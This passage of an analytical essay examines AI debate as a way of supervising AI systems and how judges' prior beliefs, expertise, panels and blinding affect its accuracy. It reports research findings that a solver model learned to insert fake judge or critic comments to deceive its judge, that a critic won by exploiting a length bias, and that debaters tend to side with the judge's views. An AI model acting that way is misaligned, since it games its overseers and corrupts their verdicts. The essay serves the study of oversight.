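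Feedback may not work if experts think it applies to someone else. After the experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants their scores so they could compare them with other people's. Public employees thought private practitioners were the ones at risk of bias, and older and younger experts blamed each other. Feedback in law also mostly teaches people to agree with other lawyers. When a law is ambiguous, such agreement may be nearly all that being correct means, but scientists can agree with one another and still be wrong.

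By these standards, a scientist reviewing a study is in a worse position than a court judge. Referees usually judge a study's methods and conclusions in the same report, so they can't ignore the results. They seldom learn that they have rejected a good paper, and many have taken a side in the dispute. Kahan and colleagues suggest that their findings give some reason to doubt that politics distorts the judgment of climate scientists, who have professional habits of their own, but they did not test any scientists. The refugee trial was close to the Norwegian researchers' own field, yet their training did not stop them from preferring it when its results were more liberal.

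## Experiments on AI debate with judges who hold prior beliefs

Three recent papers tested AI debate on judges who already leaned towards an answer, whereas judges in earlier experiments evaluated debates about unfamiliar stories. The judges in the recent papers held views about COVID-19, whether certain technologies exist, or how often an AI system is right. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure whether judges became more accurate. The referee experiments could only measure whether referees' ratings of a study changed with its results.

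### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people online and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One example is the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

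Each judge first said whether a claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer. After the debate or consultancy, the judge answered again. The researchers kept 448 sessions of each kind. Each person judged several claims, so the sessions provide less information than they would if each had a different judge.

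| Percentage of answers correct | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All judges | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that it helped mainstream judges most. The advantages differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Neither the sceptics' 4.7-point advantage (*p* = 0.2) nor the difference between the two groups (*p* = 0.13) is statistically significant. One caption gives *p* < 0.01 for the sceptics,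 but the 0.2 in the text fits the numbers much better.

Sceptics started out only 2 to 4 points less accurate than mainstream judges, so their general views about the pandemic had little effect on how many claims they got right. For example, someone who distrusts official advice on masks may readily accept the true claim that cloth masks work poorly. The sceptics could still have been biased if they did well on claims that suited them and badly on the rest. Testing this would require separate accuracy figures for the claims each group would find agreeable, but the researchers report only overall accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people with opposing attitudes, but not that it overcomes an agreement effect.

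A judge's first answer is a better guide to what they believed about a particular claim. In consultancy, 75 per cent of judges who were initially wrong changed their answer when the consultant argued for the truth, and 51 per cent of those who were initially right changed theirs when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often provoked resistance, but about 60 per cent of judges gave in to a consultant who disagreed with them. When the consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges gave it up in 61 per cent of cases and sceptics in 39 per cent, which explains much of the mainstream group's decline. The sceptics may have been warier of any confident adviser, though nobody tested this.

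Judges also judged their own accuracy more realistically after debate than after consultancy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, for which lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge with no information who always stated 50 per cent confidence would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancy.

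### Debates about unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues designed their questions so that a participant's general belief about a topic would affect their answer to a specific question about it. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, images of black holes and lab-grown models of embryos. Participants first said, for example, whether humans had built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s. In the true one, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. In the false one, it paid for exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights were not viable. A person who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will naturally prefer the false account.

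The experiments involved 507 people with no special knowledge of the topics, and each took part in only one session. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, debated for three rounds of up to 100 words each. The debaters did not know what the judge believed, which may matter because models seem inclined to tell judges what they want to hear. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on moral and other subjective questions. The researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own view and asked the model which side it would rather defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side.

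| Judges | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

The rise after debate was significant (*p* = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests), but the small fall after consultancy was not. Unlike the COVID-19 judges, these judges started with very different accuracy depending on their general belief.

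Guessing between two statements would be right half the time, so 8.7 of the 16.3 points that judges gained only brought them up to chance. Their final accuracy of 57.6 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 47 to 67, so they may have ended no more accurate than chance.

The debates conveyed real information, even though many judges were still mistaken afterwards. Judges with a false general belief began at 20 per cent accuracy, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because the belief misled them. If the debates had merely confused everyone, the accuracy of judges with a true belief would have fallen towards 50 per cent, but it rose. Of the 23 people who changed their answer, 19 changed it to the right one. Judges who began wrong switched 35 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for judges who began right, a difference that chance would produce about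 once in a hundred experiments.

It is less certain that debate worked better than consultancy here. Even when one group's change is significant and the other's is not, the difference between the two changes may not be significant. Comparing final accuracy directly, 57.6 per cent for debate and 48.75 per cent for consultancy, gives a *p* of about 0.25. Comparing how much each group changed gives about 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests, but this favours debate, because its judges by chance started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. The COVID-19 experiment is stronger evidence that debate works better than consultancy.

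Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate would improve answers to a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. In a separate group of 89 people, 50.6 per cent answered the first question correctly before the debate, and 58.4 per cent answered the new question correctly afterwards. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over, because final accuracy was almost the same as in the main debate group. But that accuracy was not significantly better than chance, and the confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15 to 13 points. With so few people, the results could have been similar even if none of the benefit had carried over.

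### Correcting mistakes and keeping right answers

The figures from the two experiments can also be divided according to whether judges began with the wrong answer or the right one:

| | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Technologies, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
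| Technologies, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate did not correct more mistakes than consultancy in either experiment. Its advantage came from judges who were right at the start and stayed right.

This makes sense given what each judge hears. In consultancy, a judge who starts with the wrong answer has about an even chance of hearing a consultant argue unopposed for the right one. In a debate, that judge always hears the case for the right answer, but also hears someone defend the wrong one. A judge who starts with the right answer is better off in a debate, because the honest debater can reply to arguments that might otherwise have persuaded the judge.

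Judges were also less likely to change their answers after a debate than after consultancy. About a quarter did so after debate in each experiment, compared with 37 per cent after consultancy on COVID-19 and 43 per cent on technologies. Most of the COVID-19 judges began with the right answer, so reluctance to switch made the group more accurate. That reluctance would help less in a group that mostly shared a false belief. Debate also helped judges correct their mistakes, since they abandoned wrong answers about three times as often as right ones.

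Strongly held mistakes may be the hardest for debate to correct. Debate corrected 62 per cent of Rahman and colleagues' judges who were wrong but less than 40 per cent confident, and consultancy corrected 54 per cent. Of those who were wrong and at least 70 per cent confident, debate corrected 33 per cent and consultancy 42 per cent. Neither difference is significant. In the technology experiments, judges with low initial confidence also improved more than confident ones, but only by about 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Both results are compatible with the larger agreement effects that Koehler and Greitemeyer found among people with stronger beliefs.

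### Voting and discussion

Combining several judges' verdicts raised accuracy further. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When they gave more weight to more confident judges, accuracy was 45.8 per cent before the debate and 65.3 per cent after it, the highest figure for people in any of their experiments.

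Weighting votes by confidence produced only two more correct groups, 47 instead of 45. Voting itself helped about as much as simple probability predicts. Individual judges were right about 58 per cent of the time after a debate, and a majority of three such judges would be right about 62 per cent of the time if their mistakes were independent. Voting helped less when most members of a group shared a false general belief. These groups improved from 19 per cent correct to 42 per cent, or 44 per cent with weighting, but were still wrong more often than right.

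Confidence helped somewhat in deciding which verdicts to trust. When the researchers kept only judgments that people made with at least 85 per cent confidence, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent, but this discarded nearly three quarters of the judgments. After consultancy, confidence rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than after debate, even though accuracy did not improve on average.

Discussion had a similar effect. In one experiment, groups of two to four people talked online for up to ten minutes after reading a debate, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy hardly changed (63.0 per cent before and 62.2 after), but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

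### Judges who expect the AI to be right

A judge may have a strong opinion about the system answering a question even without one about the question itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that an AI model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". This is more realistic than consultancy, in which the adviser is wrong half the time by design.

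Their first experiment had 192 participants. Each answered one question on medicine, one on contract law, one on evidence law and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, then questioned an AI model for as long as they liked and answered again. The model's own answer was right for three of the four questions. Half the participants also read an argument for each possible answer before the conversation, much like a one-round debate.

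Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have reached 75 per cent by accepting the model's answer every time. Reading both arguments had no significant benefit in the planned tests. Final accuracy was 73 per cent with the arguments and 69 per cent without them, so a modest benefit remains possible.

The arguments did make people less likely to follow the model. Talking to the model multiplied the odds that participants gave its answer by about 3 if they had read both arguments, and by about 5 if they had not. When the model was wrong, people who had read the arguments were significantly more accurate. A judge's help is most valuable in these cases, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

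Participants were right in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, they were partly lucky because the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, they noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several questions. A more capable model would probably contradict itself less often, so this method may stop working as models improve.

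The second experiment gave judges more time and better resources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability for each possible answer, read a detailed answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was again right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. The list did not improve average accuracy, which was 73 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it. Its suggestions may have been too weak, since experts thought that only about 40 per cent of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

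Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. So did a later group who could earn $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias and suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of an answer. A long answer can contain many true statements and a single decisive mistake, so someone who checks a few of the statements will usually find them correct.

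The narrow spread of scores suggests that people mostly followed the model. Someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would get exactly 75 per cent. Without the list, scores had a standard deviation of only 4 points, whereas chance alone would have produced one of about 6 points if people had answered independently with the same average accuracy. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73 per cent, but with a standard deviation of 12 points, and two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment. Seeing the model's answer apparently helped the weakest researchers and may have held back the strongest, though ten people are too few to be sure.

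Something other than confirmation bias could also explain the misplaced confidence. The questions GPT-4 got wrong may be ones on which easily found web pages are misleading, so an unbiased person would have gone wrong too. The researchers could have checked this by looking at how the ten people without AI answers did on those questions, but they report only overall scores for that group.

### AI models as judges

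Researchers can instruct AI judges to take on a belief, but the results are a poor guide to how people judge. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the background and COVID-19 views of each of their human judges. In debates where the debaters knew the judge's background, these imitation judges were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the people. They agreed with the corresponding person's verdicts about 66 per cent of the time. Two unrelated judges with those accuracies would agree about 61 per cent of the time, so imitating a particular person increased agreement only slightly.

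Carro and colleagues found that debate had no consistent effect on model judges. Without instructions to hold a belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the fall was just short of statistical significance. These models already knew most of the facts, so they had less to learn than the human judges. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent during the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4 to 20 per cent under the same instruction. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model balanced the two.

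Panels of model judges also behaved differently from groups of people. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after a debate changed their answer during discussion 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent of those in the majority. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. But in panels of seven that mixed models and backgrounds, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. The researchers varied the models and backgrounds together, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

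Two other papers from 2026 tested model judges on problems with checkable answers, where a judge's opinions on a disputed subject play no part. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another said whether it was correct, and a weaker model judged. Debate led to better verdicts than consultancy in three of five combinations of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two combinations where debate failed, judges did less checking when there was a critic. One of these judges, like the freelancers who followed GPT-4, relied on the critic's opinion when it should have tested it. It did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only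 16 to 31 per cent with one.

In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, debate protected a weaker judge from a model that was learning to deceive it. When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate. With a critic, the verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's best score on new problems was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when it trained on the true answers. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. The judge systematically favoured long arguments, and without a limit the critic learned, without being told of this error, to win almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues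 warn that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder for a judge to recognise on subjective questions than in mathematics.

### The missing specialists

None of the three experiments with human judges used specialists assessing disputed claims in their own field. The judges were members of the public, and Carro and colleagues chose topics that few of them would know much about. Their average confidence before a debate was 58 on a scale from 0 to 100. Specialists would probably start with firmer opinions but also be better at checking the debaters' claims, and the experiments don't show which would matter more.

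Recchia and colleagues came closest to testing expertise, because they asked their freelancers about medical and legal experience. Neither kind of experience was significantly related to the probabilities that the freelancers gave to the correct answers. But the researchers did not match experience to the subject of each question. They pooled a lawyer's results on evidence law with the same lawyer's results on surgery and Lojban, so the finding is weak evidence about how a lawyer would judge a debate about law.

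Specialists are also harder to test, because researchers must know the right answer to measure accuracy, and claims that specialists dispute often have no agreed answer. Researchers could have specialists judge debates about studies that other laboratories are about to repeat, like those in McDiarmid's research, and score the verdicts when the new results arrive. They could also add a debate to a flipped-result experiment. If specialists who had heard both sides still rated the same methods higher when they liked the results, researchers could conclude that the debate had not removed their bias, even without knowing which result was true.

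## What a biased expert judge does to a debate, and what could limit the damage

Researchers have not yet tested debate on specialists who have already taken a side, so any prediction of what such a judge would do has to combine the theory of debate with the evidence on referees and other professionals.

Suppose a judge picks the true answer in 70 per cent of debates and errs at random in the rest. Over thousands of debates, the true answer clearly earns more than the false one. But suppose that on certain questions a firm belief leads the judge to pick the true answer only 40 per cent of the time. On those questions the false answer earns more, and further debates only reinforce the wrong lesson. This may not show in the judge's overall record, because a judge who is right 73 per cent of the time on nine tenths of the questions and 40 per cent on the rest still averages about 70 per cent.

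Buhl and colleagues rely on this distinction in their safety case. They expect random errors to "wash out" during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. Their argument holds only if people's verdicts contain little systematic error and the model that learns to predict those verdicts adds little more. Researchers could test people in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but the results might not carry over to other subjects. Where no answers are known, researchers can only look for biases they have already thought of. Buhl and colleagues also say it is hard to know how much systematic error is acceptable. They expect getting good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the case.

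One safeguard is repetition, which works better against random errors than against a judge's bias. A research paper produced by the AI agent must win several debates before anyone uses it. If a false paper had an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving each debate, it would survive three in a row only one time in a thousand. But if it survives the first because its conclusion suits the judge, it will probably survive all three.

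Debaters rewarded for winning may also learn to tailor their arguments to a judge's bias. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk about his work at AISI, the cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris (2026) warned that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. Carro and colleagues cite his longer analysis with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

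### Allowing for mistakes in unknown places

Debate might still work if its rules allowed for some systematic error. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people answer all but a small fraction *ε* of questions correctly, though nobody knows which ones they get wrong. In his proposal, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may overrule the human judge's answers, but only on a fraction *ε* of all the questions the judge might face.

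This rule forces Alice to find an argument that doesn't depend on any small set of human answers. If her case depends only on the judge's opinion that one control group was adequate, Bob can overrule that opinion and win. If she has several independent lines of evidence, he may not be able to overrule enough answers to defeat them all. Irving concludes that with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement still holds after an *ε* fraction of the human answers are wrong. He is less sure what happens with realistic debaters.

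The fraction of questions a judge gets wrong also depends on which questions people count. A judge might be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions people ordinarily ask. But if half the questions trained debaters put to the judge come from that 1 per cent, the judge will be wrong half the time. Irving notes that researchers can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but must still assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

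That assumption looks especially doubtful for a specialist. Debaters have no reason to spend time on points everyone accepts, so a debate about a disputed theory should end on the points that divide the field. A specialist's beliefs may therefore affect how they judge most of the questions a debate leaves them to decide, even if those beliefs have no effect on how they judge most scientific questions.

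In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure *ε* when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that researchers could sometimes compare a judge's answers with those of a larger, more expert team that had more time. They could also raise *ε* until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly, an option he admitted "isn't amazing". A larger team is a good check on haste or ignorance, but if its members came from the judge's own school of thought, they would often repeat the judge's mistakes, and *ε* would look smaller than it is.

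Dai also worried that the rule might be too strict. The questions relevant to one narrow dispute are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to overrule every one of them and defeat a true statement. Irving's reply did not address this. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, called for a richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and he argued that some of these causes produce mostly random errors, while manipulation can push errors in a predictable direction. A prior belief does this too, but researchers can ask about it in advance and then know roughly where to expect some of the judge's mistakes. Irving's proposal does not assume they know this much.

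### The case for and against specialists

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists five weaknesses in human supervision of AI, including biased judgement and a lack of the expertise needed to check an answer. Appointing specialists should provide more of that expertise, but it could make the bias worse.

The main argument for specialists as judges is that they can check what debaters tell them. The scientists in Doebel and Hassani's experiment recognised weak experimental results that undergraduates missed. Specialists don't necessarily find mistakes unaided. The orthopaedic reviewers missed, on average, more than four of the five errors in the antibiotic trial. In a debate, however, the opposing side has every reason to point out an error, and the judge only has to confirm it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the programming and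 logic experiments described earlier, reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's opening message. It recommends finding out whether a judge responds to criticism by checking the answer or simply trusts the critic. A lay judge who hears that a trial's randomisation was faulty may have to trust the critic.

Specialists should also be harder to deceive. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges could not read the story to check what they were told, and people acting as dishonest consultants deceived them 40 per cent of the time. Judges also differed in skill. They were right in 84 per cent of debates between people, but the best two were right in all 36 that they judged. An average judge would manage that about once in 500 attempts, although picking out the best two afterwards exaggerates the difference. The debates were about fictional stories, so knowledge of a field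 played no part, and good judging seems to be partly a separate skill. Professional training may sometimes develop it, since Kahan's court judges resisted political bias when interpreting laws.

Specialists' strong beliefs may make them more biased judges, since Koehler and Greitemeyer both found larger agreement effects among people with firmer opinions. In Doebel and Hassani's study, beliefs also influenced scientists more than they influenced undergraduates.

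Specialists can find reasons for their opinions more easily than non-specialists. A person who knows 20 ways an experiment can go wrong can draw on more objections to an unwelcome argument. Debaters raise most of the objections in a debate, but the judge decides which are fatal and which are trivial. An expert judge can nearly always defend that decision, whichever way it goes.

Members of a school of thought, like Mahoney's behaviourists or the mostly left-leaning Norwegian researchers, also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Shared mistakes matter more when training an AI system than when making a single decision. Suppose lay judges are right 60 per cent of the time on every question, while specialists are right 80 per cent of the time when their field's belief is true and 40 per cent of the time when it is false. Specialists are then more accurate overall if the field is right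 about more than half of the questions. But training on many lay verdicts would favour the true answer on every question, while training on many specialist verdicts would favour the false answer wherever the field is wrong.

Lay judges would not be equally accurate on every question. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, those who held a false general belief were right only 44 per cent of the time after a debate. Lay judges also can't replace specialists on many technical questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that dividing a research problem into smaller parts does not remove the need for judgement. One part might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a specially prepared model is to whether a newer AI agent is scheming. Experts may disagree about that, and a layperson could hardly begin to answer it.

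### Panels and shared beliefs

The most obvious remedy is to have several judges vote. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, if its members are more often right than wrong and err independently. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out these assumptions and notes that correlated errors and systematic bias can weaken or reverse the majority's advantage.

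With five judges, the majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right. If *p* is each judge's chance of being right, the probability is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. Suppose each judge is normally right 70 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent of the time on questions where they all share a false belief:

| Judges on the panel | Majority right if each judge is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
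|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

Even if the judges in the last column don't confer or copy one another's votes, a larger panel more reliably reflects what such judges tend to think, and here they tend to be wrong.

Researchers could easily miss the damage. The judge described earlier is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but only 40 per cent of the time on a tenth of the questions. A panel of five such judges would be right 82 per cent of the time overall, which looks like a great improvement, but accuracy on that tenth would fall from 40 to 32 per cent.

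Panels of AI models show how much shared mistakes can reduce accuracy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority of nine AI judges was right 72.0 per cent of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Questions that were hard for every judge explained only 7 per cent of the gap. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

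According to *SLMJury* (2026), a study of smaller models as judges, if any two judges' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *K* judges reduce random variation only as much as *K*/[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] independent judges would. The errors of the study's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than three. In the same study, the best of ten three-model juries was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

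Voudouris therefore offers juries of people as only a partial remedy. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but they can amplify an error that jurors share. Carro and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. Voting raised accuracy overall but left groups with a shared false belief wrong more often than right. Carro and colleagues also caution that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results show how juries perform on average, but not how they would perform against a debater who could choose the claims that jurors judge worst.

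Mixing people with AI models should make errors less alike. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 online raters and two AI models judged 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. One model was right 65.3 per cent of the time and the majority of three raters 62.5 per cent. Always knowing which to believe would have raised accuracy to 78.0 per cent, but Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of setting up the choice between human and AI answers, and on average these did slightly worse than using the better source alone.

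Their results also suggest that judges should record an opinion before seeing an AI system's suggestions. Without assistance, raters were right on 36.7 per cent of the items that one model got wrong. With a list of that model's suggested answers, they were right on only 20.6 per cent. The comparison was not randomised, but the result resembles what happened to the freelancers who researched questions after reading GPT-4's answer.

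Discussion among judges can reduce independence in a similar way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that group members often keep what they know to themselves because they think others are better informed or because they fear disapproval. The group can then amplify its members' errors or become more extreme. A panel of specialists would be especially vulnerable to this if its most eminent member spoke first, since highly cited reviewers in the medical school experiment were the least willing to change their scores. Judges can avoid some of these effects by voting before they talk.

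An organiser could instead give more weight to the better judges. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) analyses panels in which a chair decides how much each reviewer's opinion should count, and warns that the chair may be unable to tell who is competent. A chair from the same school of thought as most of the reviewers would find this especially hard, because the reviewers who shared the chair's mistakes would seem the most competent. Researchers have tested debates judged by voting panels of lay people and AI models, but not by panels of specialists.

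### Keeping the result from the judge

Results-blind review hides the results that trigger the bias, so in principle it works even if every referee shares the same belief. Mahoney's referees recommended a manuscript without results about as favorably as one whose results supported their views, but only 14 of them read the version without results.

*BMC Psychology* later planned a much better test. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) explained why the journal would withhold results from reviewers. The announcement from its publisher, BioMed Central, *New ‘results free’ peer-review process to be piloted for academic publishing*, promised the first randomised controlled trial of the practice. According to Grant's *Reviewing Results-Free Manuscripts*, the journal would try the procedure on ten manuscripts and then randomly assign others to results-free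 or ordinary review.

Reviewers in the pilot at first saw only the rationale and methods. If the journal accepted the paper in principle, the same reviewers read the full version, and the journal could reverse its decision only if the results and discussion departed without justification from the stated aims and methods. In an early report, *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, Button, Clark and colleagues wrote that the pilot included 14 of the first 50 submissions. Six had received a first decision, after an average of 46 days compared with the journal's usual 82, and none had been rejected outright. These results suggest that the procedure is practical, but the participants had volunteered and there was no comparison group.

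The randomised comparison does not seem to have taken place. On its page about the project, *BMC Psychology* describes a pilot that authors could choose to join between 2016 and 2020, and says that the journal has since returned to its ordinary form of review. The full trial's main outcome was to be the share of positive, unclear and null findings among accepted papers. The trial could have shown whether withholding results reduces positive-outcome bias, but not whether it reduces the agreement effect, because nobody planned to ask reviewers what they believed.

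Registered reports withhold results more completely, because referees assess the plan before the researchers collect any data. The journal also commits to publishing a properly conducted study whatever it finds. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis received support in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary articles. Some of this difference may arise because researchers choose the format for riskier ideas. This comparison too measures how often results were positive, not how often they matched the referees' views. A referee who dislikes a theory can still recognise a study designed to support it and judge the plan harshly.

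A debate about a published study could begin with the findings hidden from the judge. The debaters would first argue about whether the study's design can answer the question, and the judge would record a verdict on the design before learning the result. The findings might have to be hidden from the debaters too, because their choice of objections could reveal the result. The judge could still treat a surprising result as a reason for doubt, but that doubt could no longer lower the mark for the design.

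Some forms of debate can already hide from the judge which side an answer would help. In the recursive version that Buhl and colleagues describe, debaters keep dividing the question, and the human judge decides only the last small part. A judge might have to say whether 40 participants are enough to detect an effect of a given size, without knowing which theory would benefit from the answer. This looks promising because Koehler found smaller agreement effects on specific questions, even when scientists knew the study's result.

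Hiding context from the judge also has drawbacks. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater might change the meaning of a term partway through an argument. A judge who sees only the last step would not notice. Some questions, such as how much an experiment should count towards a conclusion, make no sense without their context. Withholding results has been tried on expert referees, though without a good comparison, and has not been tested on debate judges.

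### Considering the opposite

When researchers can't hide the result, they can ask judges to imagine a different one. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in *Considering the Opposite* (1984), using the death penalty studies from the 1979 experiment. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

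Students asked to be unbiased still favoured the study that supported their views, just as students given no special instructions did. Students who considered the opposite did not show this bias. In a second experiment, on how people test ideas about someone's personality, prompting students to consider the opposite possibility also worked better than asking them to be fair.

The instruction is for each reader to do a flipped-result experiment in their head. Telling people to be fair probably fails because they already think they are, whereas imagining the opposite result gives them a specific case to compare.

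The instruction is still useful in a debate, even though an opponent always presents the other side, because hearing the opposing case doesn't make judges check their own standards. A judge can listen to both debaters and still treat a small sample as a fatal flaw in one study and a minor one in another. Before giving a verdict, the judge could be asked whether the decisive objection would have seemed just as serious if it had counted against the other side.

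Lord and colleagues' participants were students, and the evidence on professionals is less encouraging. The grid that Otzipka and Volbert gave German psychologists and students made no significant difference to their judgements, though this is only a rough guide because filling it in means comparing rival explanations rather than imagining a reversed result. A specialist may also be good at explaining why the opposite result would have deserved different treatment. Considering the opposite has worked on lay people, but none of the debate experiments described earlier tried it on a judge, and its effect on specialists defending their own theories is unknown.

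### Recording beliefs and choosing opponents

Asking judges what they believe before a debate can make their verdicts more useful, though not fairer. Take a specialist who believes theory A and, as in the earlier example, is right 80 per cent of the time when A is true and 40 per cent of the time when it is false. This judge therefore votes for A in 60 per cent of debates even when it is false. For someone who starts undecided, a vote for A should raise the probability of A only to 57 per cent. A vote against A should raise the probability that A is false to 67 per cent, because this judge votes against A twice as often when it is false as when it is true.

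An organiser who knows the judge's belief can therefore give more weight to verdicts that go against it. *Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal for debate experiments, suggests modelling judges with signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to tell true from false separately from their readiness to give one answer. On the usual version of that theory, the specialist in the example can tell true from false as well as an unbiased judge who is right 62 per cent of the time on every question. If A is true half the time, the biased specialist is right 60 per cent of the time on average. The belief lowers the judge's overall accuracy by only two percentage points, but it concentrates the mistakes where they would mislead training most.

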